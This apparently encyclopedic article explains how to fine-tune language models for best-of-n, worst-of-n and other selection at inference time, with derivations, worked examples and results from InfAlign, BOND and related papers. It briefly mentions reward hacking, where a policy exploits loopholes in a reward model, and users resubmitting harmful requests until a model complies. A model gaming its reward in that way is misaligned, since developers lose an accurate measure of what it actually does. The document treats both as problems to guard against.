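# Fine-tuning language models for best-of-n and other selection at inference time

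## What changes when a system samples several answers and keeps one?

A language model samples its answers, so repeated runs on the same prompt give different ones. Many systems draw several answers, score each one, and return the one with the highest score. Fine-tuning for selection adjusts a model's weights for use inside such a system. Ordinary fine-tuning improves the answer a user would get from a single sample, without accounting for the selection step. The model that is best for one sample may not be best when the system keeps the highest-scoring of eight.

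Two papers, released as preprints in December 2024 and published in conference proceedings in 2025, describe this problem for language models. In *InfAlign*, Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025) changed the training reward to suit the selection procedure. In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) trained a model through the selection step itself. Chow and colleagues give the example of a mathematics problem, where a model allowed several attempts may do better if it is trained to try different strategies than if it is trained to make every attempt its best guess.

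### The usual objective

A *policy* $\pi$ is a language model seen as a probability distribution over responses. It gives each response $y$ to a prompt $x$ a probability $\pi(y \mid x)$. *BOND* (Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues, 2024) describes the three stages in which developers generally train a policy. They pre-train a model to predict the next token on large corpora, fine-tune it on example responses so that it follows instructions, and then apply reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to improve its responses further. The policy that enters the third stage is the *reference policy*, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$.

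RLHF needs a number to maximize, and a *reward model* supplies it. This is a learned function $r(x,y)$ that scores a response to a prompt, usually after training on human preferences. Reward models have loopholes, and a policy that maximizes the score without restraint tends to end up in them ("reward hacking"). It can also lose abilities that it had before. The standard remedy is to subtract a penalty for moving away from the reference policy:

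$$\max_\pi \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[\,r(x,y)\,] \;-\; \beta \, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

The *KL divergence* in the second term is the average, over responses from $\pi$, of $\log \pi(y \mid x) - \log \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)$. It is measured in nats and is zero only when the two distributions are the same. A policy that drops half of the reference policy's probability mass and doubles the rest has a KL divergence of $\log 2$, about 0.69 nats. An extra nat of KL divergence improves the objective only if it raises the average reward by more than $\beta$.

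This problem has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, \exp(r(x,y)/\beta)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ is whatever constant makes the probabilities sum to one. The proof takes one substitution, which Dai and Du (2026), in *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning*, write out in a tutorial. Solving the formula for $r$ and putting the result back into the objective turns the objective into $-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*) + \beta \log Z(x)$. The second term does not depend on $\pi$, and the first is at most zero, so the maximum lies at $\pi = \pi^*$.

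The optimum is therefore a reweighted version of the reference policy. If two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and their rewards differ by $\beta$, the optimum makes the better one about 2.7 times as likely as the other. When the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, and $\beta$ shrinks towards zero, the optimum approaches the reference policy conditioned on being correct, which removes the wrong answers and keeps the correct ones in their original proportions.

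The expectation in the objective is over a single response sampled from $\pi$, and the objective does not depend on how many responses the finished system will sample.

### Best-of-n and its relatives

In *best-of-n* sampling, the system draws $n$ responses independently from the policy and returns the one that a *verifier* scores highest. The verifier can be a reward model, another learned scorer, or an exact check such as unit tests. Chow and colleagues distinguish the verifier's score from the true reward, because a verifier is usually a model trained to predict that reward and can be wrong.

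Selection changes the distribution of what the user sees, and the change has a simple form. Let $F(y)$ be the share of the policy's responses that score no higher than $y$. If ties never happen, best-of-n returns $y$ with probability (strictly, density)

$$\pi_{\text{BoN}}(y \mid x) = n\,\pi(y \mid x)\,F(y)^{n-1},$$

because $y$ has to be one of the $n$ draws and the other $n-1$ all have to score lower. With four samples, a response at the median becomes half as likely as before, one at the 90th percentile about 2.9 times as likely, and one at the very top four times as likely. As Dai and Du note, the KL divergence between the selected response's distribution and the original policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$, which is 0.64 nats for four samples. The quantile $F$, measured among the reference policy's responses with ties counting half, is what Balashankar and colleagues call the *calibrated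 reward*. It runs from 0 to 1 whatever scale the reward model uses.

Sessa and colleagues point out that generating $n$ responses generally takes $n$ times as much computation as generating one. Systems use the extra computation where scoring an answer is easier than producing a good one. In open-ended dialogue, a reward model can rerank candidate replies. In mathematics, a program can compare final answers with a known solution, or a learned verifier can score the attempts when the solution is unknown.

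Tests can be used to check code, though the right tests may not exist yet. Stanford Scaling Intelligence, a university research lab, describes a system called CodeMonkeys that repairs reported issues in software repositories. It samples 10 candidate edits per issue, each paired with a test that the model has written. The three edits that pass the most tests go to a separate model-driven step, which picks the final edit. Software agents still use this kind of verifier-guided selection, and *LatentSift* (2026) is an attempt to reduce the computation it requires by scoring candidates from states that the agent's model has already produced.

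Two variants need no verifier in this sense. Majority voting returns the most common final answer among the samples. A user who resubmits a harmful request until the model complies is, in effect, selecting the worst of $n$ responses. Balashankar and colleagues call this *worst-of-n* and treat it like any other selection procedure, but with the sign reversed.

### How to measure a policy under selection

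The *win rate* of one policy over another is the probability that a response from the first scores above a response from the second, with ties counting half. Researchers commonly report the win rate of a policy after RLHF over its reference policy. The *inference-time win rate* is the win rate after applying the same selection procedure to both policies' responses.

Where answers are simply right or wrong, the usual measure is *pass@k*, the probability that at least one of $k$ sampled responses is correct. On a problem that the policy solves with probability $p$ per sample, pass@k is $1-(1-p)^k$, and pass@1 is ordinary accuracy. Evaluators do not know $p$, so they draw a larger number $m$ of responses, count the $c$ correct ones, and compute the fraction of all $k$-sized subsets that contain a correct response:

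$$1 - \binom{m-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{m}{k}.$$

Takashiro, Nishimori and colleagues (2026), in *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients*, drew 1,024 responses per problem for this purpose. *Max@k*, the expected highest reward among $k$ samples, extends pass@k to graded rewards. *Coverage* is the share of problems in a set for which at least one sampled response is correct, so its expected value with $k$ samples per problem is the average pass@k.

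These measures describe the candidates, but the user receives only the selected one. An exact verifier always selects a correct candidate if there is one, so best-of-n accuracy equals pass@n. With a learned verifier, best-of-n accuracy can be much lower. Chow and colleagues tested Gemma 2B, a small open model from Google, on the MATH benchmark of competition problems. Before any special training, its pass@32 was 60.0%, while best-of-32 with their verifier got 26.8%.

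### Two small examples

Suppose every response from a steady policy scores 0.6, while each response from an uneven policy scores 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise. On a single sample, the steady policy is better, with a mean score of 0.6 against 0.3. If the system draws four responses and keeps the best, the steady policy still scores 0.6, but the uneven policy's expected score rises to 0.76, because the probability that all four of its responses score 0 is only $0.7^4 \approx 0.24$.

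The win rate also reverses. The steady policy wins 70% of single-sample comparisons but only 24% when both policies use best-of-four. With two samples, the uneven policy wins 51% of the time, but its expected best reward is 0.51, below the steady policy's 0.6. Which policy is better therefore depends on both $n$ and whether we compare average reward or win rate.

In the second example, the policies differ in how their success is spread across two problems. A "narrow" policy solves the first problem with probability 0.9 and never solves the second, while a "broad" policy solves them with probabilities 0.4 and 0.3. The narrow policy has the higher mean accuracy, 0.45 against 0.35. With eight samples per problem, it almost certainly solves the first problem but still never solves the second, so its average pass@8 is 0.50. The broad policy reaches 0.98 on the first and 0.94 on the second, an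 average of 0.96.

| Samples per problem | 1 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady policy, expected best reward | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| Uneven policy, expected best reward | 0.30 | 0.51 | 0.76 | 0.94 |
| Narrow policy, average pass@k | 0.45 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Broad policy, average pass@k | 0.35 | 0.58 | 0.82 | 0.96 |

Raising the narrow policy's success rate on the first problem from 0.9 to 1 adds 0.05 to mean accuracy and practically nothing to pass@8. Raising its success rate on the second problem from 0 to 0.1 also adds 0.05 to mean accuracy, but it adds 0.28 to pass@8. A training objective that scores single samples rewards both improvements equally.

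Both examples assume a scorer that recognizes the best response. If the system picked among the eight at random, the broad policy would fall back to 0.35. A user who gets only one sample is worse off with the broad policy or the uneven one, no matter how good the scorer is.

### Training for selection is not best-of-n distillation

A second line of work also uses best-of-n in training, but aims to make it unnecessary at inference time. *Best-of-n distillation* trains a policy so that a single sample from it resembles the response that best-of-n would have selected from the reference policy's samples. The system then generates one response instead of $n$.

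Sessa and colleagues treat this as matching one distribution to another. Taking the logarithm of the best-of-n formula above, with the reference policy generating the samples, gives $\log \pi_{\text{ref}} + (n-1)\log F + \log n$. This has the same form as the RLHF optimum, with the logarithm of the reward quantile as the reward and $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. Their method, BOND, estimates the quantile by sampling from the reference policy, then trains the policy to match the target by minimizing a weighted sum of two KL divergences. Minimizing the first amounts to supervised fine-tuning on best-of-n winners, which spreads probability over everything the target might return. Minimizing the second concentrates probability on the target's most likely responses. Since best-of-n applied to a best-of-n policy is best-of-$n^2$, they can also keep $n$ as small as 2 and repeat the distillation.

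Latency can force a system to use selection during training instead of at inference. *Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (2026) concerns a live voice system, which could not stream its reply during generation if it had to wait for complete candidates before selecting one. Its method resamples alternatives to weak turns in real dialogues, scores them, and trains on pairs of the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring candidates.

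Dai and Du distinguish distillation from training for selection by what remains at inference time. After distillation, a single sample has to be good. Training for selection keeps best-of-n in the finished system and changes the policy that generates the samples, so only one of the $n$ responses has to be good and the others can differ. These goals differ widely in the second example, where perfect distillation of best-of-eight from the broad policy would give single-sample success rates of 0.98 and 0.94. From the narrow policy, it would give nearly 1 and still 0, because best-of-n only reweights responses that the policy already produces. Keeping selection at inference also lets a developer replace the verifier without retraining the generator, but it requires generating $n$ samples for every prompt.

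### Earlier work on the best of several trials

Optimizing for the best of several trials predates its use on today's language models. In *Leveraging Grammar and Reinforcement Learning for Neural Program Synthesis*, Bunel, Hausknecht and colleagues (2018) trained a network to write small programs from input-output examples, a task where a system can run candidate programs and discard those that fail. They maximized the expected reward of the best of $C$ programs. For a reward of 0 or 1, this is one minus the failure probability raised to the power $C$, the formula for pass@k. They computed rewards over the likeliest programs from a beam search, which extends only the most probable partial programs at each step. With this method, training for the expected correctness of a single program raised the accuracy of the top-ranked program from 71.9% under supervised training to 75.7%, but lowered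 the chance of a correct program among the top 50 from 86.4% to 83.5%. The top predictions had become variants of one program, differing only by moves that cancel out. The best-of-$C$ objective raised top-ranked accuracy to 76.2% and recovered most of the loss in the top 50, reaching 85.9%.

Petersen, Mundhenk and colleagues (2019) met the same mismatch in *Deep symbolic regression*, where they searched for formulas that fit data. Policy gradients optimize an average, but the researcher keeps only the best formula found, which they called the "expectation problem". They instead maximized the mean reward of the top fraction $\varepsilon$ of samples and ignored the rest. They wanted the best result of one long search, whereas a language model has to produce a good candidate for every new prompt. Takashiro and colleagues credit the first policy gradient for max@k itself to a 2023 paper by Koyamada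 and others that shares an author with theirs.

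## Why is the usual RLHF optimum not the best policy under selection?

*Learning Stratified Policies for Inference-Time Objectives* (2026) still describes the expected reward of a single response as a standard objective for post-training. To prove that the optimum of such an objective can be wrong for best-of-n, we need only two policies at the same KL divergence from the reference policy, where the one that wins more single comparisons wins fewer after selection. Such a pair is easy to construct if we replace each response's raw score with its rank among the reference policy's responses.

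### From scores to quantiles

Written out for a response $y$ and a fresh response $z$ from the reference policy, the calibrated reward is

$$C(x,y) = \Pr[r(x,z) < r(x,y)] + \tfrac{1}{2}\Pr[r(x,z) = r(x,y)].$$

Suppose the reference policy has three possible answers to a prompt, with probabilities 0.2, 0.5 and 0.3 from worst to best. Their calibrated rewards are 0.1, 0.45 and 0.85.

The calibrated reward depends only on the order of the scores, so applying any strictly increasing function to the reward, such as cubing it, leaves the calibrated reward unchanged, as Balashankar and colleagues prove. This is convenient because human comparisons show which response people prefer but don't fix a scale for the reward. In *BoNBoN Alignment for Large Language Models and the Sweetness of Best-of-n Sampling*, Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch (2024) study win rates because an average of raw rewards depends on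 the reward model's arbitrary scale and a win rate does not. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) point out in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that a policy's win rate over the reference policy is its average calibrated reward, since $C(x,y)$ is the chance that $y$ beats a response from the reference policy.

If rewards vary continuously and no two responses to a prompt share a score, the calibrated reward is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 under the reference policy. For any $u$ between 0 and 1, let $y_u$ be the response whose calibrated reward is $u$. By definition, a share $u$ of the reference policy's responses score no higher than $y_u$, and these are exactly the responses whose calibrated reward is at most $u$. The probability that a sampled response has a calibrated reward of at most $u$ is therefore $u$, so the distribution is uniform. *Quantile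 Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) uses the same argument and calls the result well known.

For every prompt, reference policy and reward model, the responses now lie on a line from 0 (worst) to 1 (best), and the reference policy is uniform on it. Any other policy is a density $f(u)$ on this line. From here on, $F(u)$ is the probability that the policy's response falls at quantile $u$ or below. Because each quantile belongs to one response, $f(u)$ is also the ratio of that response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference policy, and the KL divergence from the reference policy is $\int_0^1 f(u)\log f(u)\,du$.

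### The best-of-n win rate

Let both policies draw $n$ responses and keep the best. The trained policy's best response lies at or below $u$ only if all $n$ of its responses do, which has probability $F(u)^n$. For the reference policy the same probability is $u^n$, so its best response has density $n u^{n-1}$. If the reference policy's best response lands at $u$, the trained policy wins with probability $1 - F(u)^n$. Averaging over $u$ gives the inference-time win rate for best-of-n:

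$$W_n = \int_0^1 \bigl(1 - F(u)^n\bigr)\, n u^{n-1}\,du = 1 - n\int_0^1 F(u)^n u^{n-1}\,du.$$

We can check the formula in two cases. If training has changed nothing, then $F(u)=u$, the integral is $1/(2n)$, and $W_n$ is one half. If $n=1$, the formula becomes $1-\int_0^1 F(u)\,du$, which is the policy's average quantile and so its ordinary win rate.

Balashankar and colleagues derived this formula by extending a single-sample calculation by Gui and colleagues. They also proved that if the training reward is a function of the quantile, neither the win rate nor the KL divergence depends on the reward model or the reference policy. This holds for best-of-n, worst-of-n and any other procedure that reweights responses by quantile alone. An example worked out on the line therefore applies to every language model that meets the continuity assumption.

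### Two policies at the same KL divergence

Since the ordinary win rate is the average of $u$, maximizing it under a KL penalty is RLHF with $u$ as the reward. The exact solution from the previous section then gives a density proportional to $e^{cu}$, where $c = 1/\beta$:

$$f(u) = \frac{c\,e^{cu}}{e^c-1}.$$

Gui and colleagues prove that no policy with the same KL divergence has a higher single-sample win rate. They also give both quantities in closed form:

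$$W_1 = \frac{(c-1)e^c+1}{c\,(e^c-1)}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = c\,W_1 - \log\frac{e^c-1}{c}.$$

When $c = 1.845$, we have $e^c \approx 6.328$. The win rate is then $6.347/9.830 \approx 0.646$, and the KL divergence is $1.1913 - 1.0605 \approx 0.131$ nats. This "exponential policy" multiplies the probability of the worst responses by about 0.35 and that of the best by about 2.19, with a smooth rise in between.

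The rival policy is cruder. It multiplies the probability of every response in the top tenth by 2.825, which brings that group's total from 0.1 to 0.2825, and scales everything else down by the same factor, $0.7175/0.9 \approx 0.797$. Its KL divergence is

$$0.2825\log 2.825 + 0.7175\log 0.797 \approx 0.293 - 0.163 \approx 0.131,$$

the same as before. (The first line of arithmetic gives 0.130 from the rounded terms and 0.1308 from the unrounded ones.) On single samples this "top-tenth policy" does much worse. The average quantile is 0.95 within the top tenth and 0.45 below it, so its win rate is $0.2825 \times 0.95 + 0.7175 \times 0.45 \approx 0.591$.

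With best-of-four, the order reverses. For the top-tenth policy, $F(u)$ is $0.797u$ up to 0.9 and $2.825u - 1.825$ above it. The integral in the win-rate formula splits at 0.9:

$$4\int_0^{0.9} (0.797u)^4 u^3\,du \approx 0.087, \qquad 4\int_{0.9}^{1} (2.825u-1.825)^4 u^3\,du \approx 0.204.$$

The policy therefore wins with probability $1 - 0.087 - 0.204 \approx 0.709$. For the exponential policy, $F(u) = (e^{cu}-1)/(e^c-1)$. Expanding the fourth power leaves integrals of $u^3$ times an exponential, which together come to 0.324, so the win rate is 0.676. The exponential policy is provably best for one sample, but its win rate here is more than three percentage points below the crude policy's.

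| Win rate over the reference policy, both using best-of-n | n = 1 | n = 2 | n = 3 | n = 4 | very large n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential policy | 64.6% | 66.5% | 67.2% | 67.6% | 68.7% |
| Top-tenth policy | 59.1% | 64.9% | 68.6% | 70.9% | 73.9% |

Below-median responses explain most of the reversal. The exponential policy cuts their probability from 50% to 28%, which helps a great deal when the user gets the first response. The top-tenth policy cuts it only to 40%. But best-of-four returns a below-median response only when all four draws are below the median, which happens 0.7% of the time with the exponential policy and 2.5% with the top-tenth policy. Selection was already removing the bad responses, so most of the KL divergence used to suppress them improved the final response very little.

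Selection also makes the reference policy harder to beat. Its best of four responses lies at quantile 0.8 on average, so beating it usually takes a response near the top. At least one of four draws lands in the top tenth 34% of the time for the reference policy, 59% for the exponential policy and 73% for the top-tenth policy. As $n$ grows, only the density at the very top matters, and the win rate approaches $f(1)/(1+f(1))$, which is shown in the last column of the table.

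Best-of-n distillation does no better here. Gui and colleagues show that the best-of-n distribution nearly achieves the highest possible single-sample win rate for its KL divergence. Its distribution function is $u^m$, where $m$ is the number of samples it imitates, and Beirami and colleagues note that the formula extends to non-integer $m$. With $m = 1.75$, the KL divergence is again 0.131 nats, and the single-sample win rate is $m/(m+1)$, or 63.6%. Putting $F(u)=u^m$ into the formula for $W_n$ gives $m/(m+1)$ for every $n$, so the distilled policy also wins 63.6% at best-of-four, seven points behind the top-tenth policy.

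The top-tenth policy is only a counterexample. The best policy for four samples has a smoother density, and training can reach it by transforming the reward. Balashankar and colleagues plotted the best-of-four win rate over a range of KL divergences and found suboptimal curves for both the quantile reward, which gives the exponential policy, and its logarithm, which gives the distilled policy.

Developers often train on raw scores instead of quantiles. The optimum's density over quantiles is then proportional to $e^{r(u)/\beta}$, where $r(u)$ is the score at quantile $u$, so its shape depends on how the reward model spreads its scores on each prompt. If the scores rise steeply only near the top quantiles, ordinary RLHF may happen to produce a policy close to one that suits best-of-four.

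### When the mismatch disappears

With $n=1$ there is nothing to reconcile, because $W_1$ is the ordinary win rate.

The two objectives also agree if there is no KL penalty, the model can represent any distribution, and the scorer is exact. The best single-sample policy then always returns the top-scoring response, so drawing more samples cannot improve on it. For right-or-wrong rewards, *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (Davis and Recht, 2025) makes the corresponding point about a family of training objectives that increase with the probability of a correct answer. A sufficiently expressive model maximizes all of them by putting all its probability on correct answers.

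Many different policies can maximize expected reward. Dymetman (2026), in *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning*, observes that a policy that always repeats one correct answer gets the same expected reward as one that keeps the reference policy's full variety of correct answers. Both also score 1 on pass@k, so that metric doesn't distinguish them either. Balashankar and colleagues criticize the objective of Chow and colleagues, which has no KL penalty, on these grounds. They call its optimum degenerate and unsuitable when a model has to keep its other abilities.

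Real training stops well short of this limit because the penalty keeps the policy near the reference policy, and a finite model may be unable to improve on one prompt without getting worse on another. Constraints like these are why the narrow and broad policies of the previous section differ. A model that could solve both problems every time would do so under either objective.

Where the penalty applies also matters. Balashankar and colleagues considered penalizing the KL divergence between the *selected* responses of the two policies. A change of variables would then turn the task into a standard alignment problem, with the selected response in place of the sampled one. They kept the penalty on the policy itself because the model has to remain usable for other tasks and with other inference procedures.

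The remaining case is a single prompt with a binary reward. If the reference policy answers correctly with probability $p_0$, a wrong answer has a calibrated reward of $(1-p_0)/2$ and a correct one has $1-p_0/2$, so the gap between them is one half for every $p_0$. An increasing transformation of the reward can only change the size of this gap. If the new gap is $\Delta$, the KL-regularized optimum multiplies the odds of a correct answer by $e^{\Delta/\beta}$, so doubling the gap has the same effect as halving $\beta$. The relative probabilities among correct answers, and among wrong answers, stay the same as in the reference policy.

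All the possible optima therefore lie on one curve, and Dymetman gives it in closed form. With $\lambda = \Delta/\beta$, the success rate and its cost are

$$\mu = \frac{p_0 e^{\lambda}}{1-p_0+p_0e^{\lambda}}, \qquad \mathrm{KL} = \mu\log\frac{\mu}{p_0} + (1-\mu)\log\frac{1-\mu}{1-p_0}.$$

On this one prompt, ordinary training with a suitable $\beta$ can reach every policy that training for pass@4 can reach. Davis and Recht make the more general point that, with only one question, maximizing any increasing function of the success probability is the same problem.

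With several prompts, pass@k and the ordinary objective differ again, but only in how much weight they give each prompt. The gradient of pass@k on a prompt is the ordinary gradient times $k(1-p)^{k-1}$, where $p$ is the current success rate. For $k=4$, this factor is 2.9 at a success rate of 10% and 0.004 at 90%. *Advantage Shaping as Surrogate Reward Maximization* (2025) derives this reweighting, and *Token Hidden Reward* (2025) stresses that such weights are the same for every response to a given question.

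Suppose the reference policy solves two equally common prompts 10% and 50% of the time, and training can adjust each success rate freely. Ordinary RLHF with a 0/1 reward and $\beta=0.5$ multiplies the odds of success by $e^2$ on both prompts, which raises the success rates to 45% and 88%, with a total KL divergence of 0.74 nats. Maximizing average pass@4 with the same total KL divergence gives success rates of 56% and 70% instead.

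| Same total KL divergence | Hard prompt | Easier prompt | Average pass@1 | Average pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | 10% | 50% | 30.0% | 64.1% |
| Optimum for pass@1 | 45% | 88% | 66.6% | 95.4% |
| Optimum for pass@4 | 56% | 70% | 62.9% | 97.7% |

The gain with four samples is 2.3 percentage points, but a user who draws only one sample loses 3.7 points. The relative probability of two correct answers has not changed on either prompt.

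### What the two assumptions contribute

The formulas are exact under the continuity assumption, which makes the reference policy uniform on the quantile line. A real model's responses are discrete, and some may tie. Gui and colleagues consider the assumption mild because the number of possible responses is so large. Beirami and colleagues bound the error for best-of-n sampling from the reference policy. If no response has a probability above $\delta$, the win rate over a single reference sample is within $(n-1)\delta/2$ of the continuous value, $n/(n+1)$, and the KL divergence is within $2n(n-1)\delta$ of its formula. For four samples and $\delta = 0.001$, these errors are at most 0.0015 and 0.024.

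The approximation is poor for prompts with short, predictable answers. Using Gemma 9B, Beirami and colleagues found the KL formula loose at around 20 samples on prompts such as "What is the capital of France?" In their simplest example, two answers are equally likely and one is better. The win rate of best-of-n over a single sample then approaches 75% as $n$ grows, whereas the continuous formula approaches 100%. With only two reward levels, the problem is the binary one above, and there is no mismatch within a prompt. The mismatch returns with as few as three levels, because a transformation can then change the size of one gap between levels relative to the other.

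The second assumption is that the same score both selects the response and decides which response wins. Without it, $F(u)^n$ no longer describes the quality of the selected response. If training used the true reward but the scorer at inference time were pure noise, best-of-four would return a random sample, and the exponential policy would again beat the top-tenth policy, by 64.6% to 59.1%. Actual scorers fall between pure noise and perfect accuracy. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) shows that selecting among $n$ responses can magnify a learned scorer's average error in pairwise comparisons by a factor of at most $n$, because selection never makes any response more than $n$ times as likely. Balashankar and colleagues make the same-score assumption in their theory but drop it in their experiments, where a separate, larger model judges the responses.

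## Which reward should training use for a given selection procedure?

The top-tenth policy beats the RLHF optimum at best-of-four but is not the best policy available. To find the best one, Balashankar and colleagues start from the quantity that matters after selection. They treat a selection procedure as a map $\mathcal{T}$, which turns the policy's distribution $\pi$ into the distribution of the responses that users see, $\mathcal{T}_\pi$. InfAlign's objective is the inference-time win rate minus the usual penalty:

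$$\max_\pi \; W^{\mathcal{T}}(\pi \succ \pi_{\text{ref}} \mid x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}).$$

If $\mathcal{T}$ changes nothing, this is the objective of IPO, an existing alignment method. For other procedures, the win rate is not an average of a fixed score for each response, so standard RLHF software cannot maximize it directly. Balashankar and colleagues therefore look for a reward $\mathcal{R}$ with which standard RLHF reaches the same optimum.

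### A suitable reward always exists

Their Lemma 1 states that there is such a reward for any selection procedure, reference policy, reward model and $\beta > 0$. The proof is almost immediate. Let $\pi^*$ be a policy that maximizes InfAlign's objective, and set

$$\mathcal{R}(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)}.$$

The RLHF optimum for a reward $\mathcal{R}$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{\mathcal{R}/\beta}$, which here equals $\pi^*$.

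The lemma depends on the KL penalty. *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs* (Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues, 2021) studies reinforcement learning without one, and shows that a fixed reward cannot express goals, such as pure exploration, that are convex functions of how often an agent visits each state and takes each action. Expected reward is linear in the policy's probabilities, so some policy that always makes the same choice attains the maximum. If the goal is to spread probability over many choices, a reward can at best make the desired policy tie with others. With a KL penalty, each reward has exactly one optimal policy, and we can invert the formula to get a reward from the policy.

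Lemma 1 is no help in finding $\pi^*$, because we need to know $\pi^*$ to write down the reward.

### The reward is a derivative

Theorem 1 has more content. Suppose the win rate is differentiable in the probability of each response. At a maximum, no small shift of probability between responses can improve the objective. With a Lagrange multiplier $\alpha$ to keep the probabilities summing to one, this condition is

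$$\frac{\partial W^{\mathcal{T}}}{\partial \pi(y\mid x)} - \beta\left(\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + 1\right) + \alpha = 0.$$

Solving for $\pi$ gives two coupled equations:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{\mathcal{R}(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad \mathcal{R}(x,y) = \left.\frac{\partial W^{\mathcal{T}}(\pi\succ\pi_{\text{ref}}\mid x)}{\partial \pi(y\mid x)}\right|_{\pi=\pi^*}.$$

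The reward for a response is thus the rate at which the win rate rises as that response becomes more likely. This rate depends on what else the policy produces, so a mediocre response earns some reward when the policy's other samples are poor but almost none when the $n$ draws usually include a better candidate.

Balashankar and colleagues expand the derivative as

$$\mathcal{R}(x,y) = \sum_z C_{\mathcal{T}_{\text{ref}}}(x,z)\,\frac{\partial \mathcal{T}_\pi(z\mid x)}{\partial\pi(y\mid x)}.$$

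The first factor is the probability that $z$ beats the response selected from the reference policy. The second is the rate at which the probability that $z$ is the final answer increases as the policy produces $y$ more often. Without selection, the second factor is 1 when $z=y$ and 0 otherwise, so the reward reduces to the calibrated reward.

The equations suggest an iterative method that computes the reward at the reference policy, solves RLHF for that reward, and repeats both steps with the new policy. Balashankar and colleagues see two obstacles. The sum runs over every possible response, and with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens there are about $10^{470}$ responses of 100 tokens. They also had no guarantee that the iteration would reach the optimum.

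### Procedures that depend only on rank

The first obstacle disappears for what Balashankar and colleagues call *calibrated procedures*. These reweight each response by a function $g$ of its reward quantile among the policy's own responses:

$$\mathcal{T}_\pi(y\mid x) \propto \pi(y\mid x)\; g\bigl(C_{r,\pi}(x,y)\bigr).$$

Best-of-n is calibrated, with $g(u)=u^{n-1}$, and so is worst-of-n, with $g(u)=(1-u)^{n-1}$. Majority voting isn't calibrated, because it depends on how many samples agree, not on the reward. Soft best-of-n samples responses approximately in proportion to $\pi\,e^{r/\tau}$, with temperature $\tau$. It isn't calibrated either, because its weights depend on raw scores.

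For a calibrated procedure, we can work entirely on the quantile line from the previous section, where the reference policy is uniform. Let the training reward be $\Phi(u)$, some function of the calibrated reward $u$. The RLHF optimum then has density

$$f(u) = \frac{e^{\Phi(u)/\beta}}{\int_0^1 e^{\Phi(v)/\beta}\,dv},$$

with distribution function $F$. A response at quantile $u$ among the reference policy's responses is at quantile $F(u)$ among the trained policy's own, so the selected response has a density proportional to $f(u)\,g(F(u))$. The reference policy's selected response has a density proportional to $g(u)$. Only $\Phi$, $\beta$ and $g$ appear in these expressions, which is why neither the win rate nor the KL divergence depends on the language model or the reward model.

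Balashankar and colleagues could therefore search for good transformations using a toy model whose "responses" are numbers drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, where each number is its own reward. Evaluating a transformation then takes a few one-dimensional integrals and no training run.

### The rewards for best-of-n and worst-of-n

The best-of-n win rate is $1 - n\int_0^1 F(v)^n v^{n-1}\,dv$. Suppose we add a small amount of probability $\varepsilon$ at quantile $u$. This raises $F(v)$ by $\varepsilon$ for every $v \ge u$ and leaves it unchanged below $u$. Differentiating with respect to $\varepsilon$ gives

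$$\Phi_{\text{best}}(u) = -n^2\int_u^1 F(v)^{n-1}v^{n-1}\,dv, \qquad f(u)\propto e^{\Phi_{\text{best}}(u)/\beta}.$$

(The added probability has to come from somewhere, but that changes the reward only by a constant, which cancels when we normalize $f$.)

The slope of this reward is the product of $n$, $F(u)^{n-1}$ and $n u^{n-1}$. A slight improvement to a response changes the outcome only if the policy's other $n-1$ samples are all worse, which has probability $F(u)^{n-1}$, and the reference policy's best response lies just above the response's old quantile, which has density $n u^{n-1}$. The remaining factor of $n$ arises because any of the $n$ samples could be the one that improves.

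For worst-of-n, the reward measures safety, and the trained policy wins if its worst response is safer than the reference policy's worst. The reference policy's worst response has density $n(1-u)^{n-1}$, and all $n$ of the trained policy's responses lie above $u$ with probability $(1-F(u))^n$. The win rate and its derivative are therefore

$$W = n\int_0^1 (1-F(u))^n(1-u)^{n-1}\,du, \qquad \Phi_{\text{worst}}(u) = -n^2\int_u^1 (1-F(v))^{n-1}(1-v)^{n-1}\,dv.$$

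In both cases $\Phi$ and $F$ depend on each other. Balashankar and colleagues solve each pair of equations by iteration and call the results fixed-point transformations. Each value of $\beta$ has its own transformation.

We can do the first step by hand. For the reference policy, $F(v)=v$, and the best-of-n reward becomes

$$-n^2\int_u^1 v^{2n-2}\,dv = \frac{n^2}{2n-1}\,u^{2n-1} - \frac{n^2}{2n-1}.$$

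Without the constant, the reward is $\frac{16}{7}u^7$ for $n=4$ and $u$ for $n=1$, which is the reward for a single sample. The same calculation for worst-of-n gives $-\frac{n^2}{2n-1}(1-u)^{2n-1}$, which is $-\frac{16}{7}(1-u)^7$ for $n=4$.

These functions give very different rewards for the same improvement. The table shows the gain in reward from moving a response from quantile 0.2 to 0.5, and from 0.8 to 0.95. Because the reward is a derivative of the win rate, each entry also approximates how many percentage points the win rate gains when one percentage point of the reference policy's probability makes that move.

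| Selection procedure | Reward | From 0.2 to 0.5 | From 0.8 to 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single sample | $u$ | 0.30 | 0.15 |
| Best-of-four | $\frac{16}{7}u^7$ | 0.018 | 1.12 |
| Worst-of-four | $-\frac{16}{7}(1-u)^7$ | 0.46 | 0.00003 |

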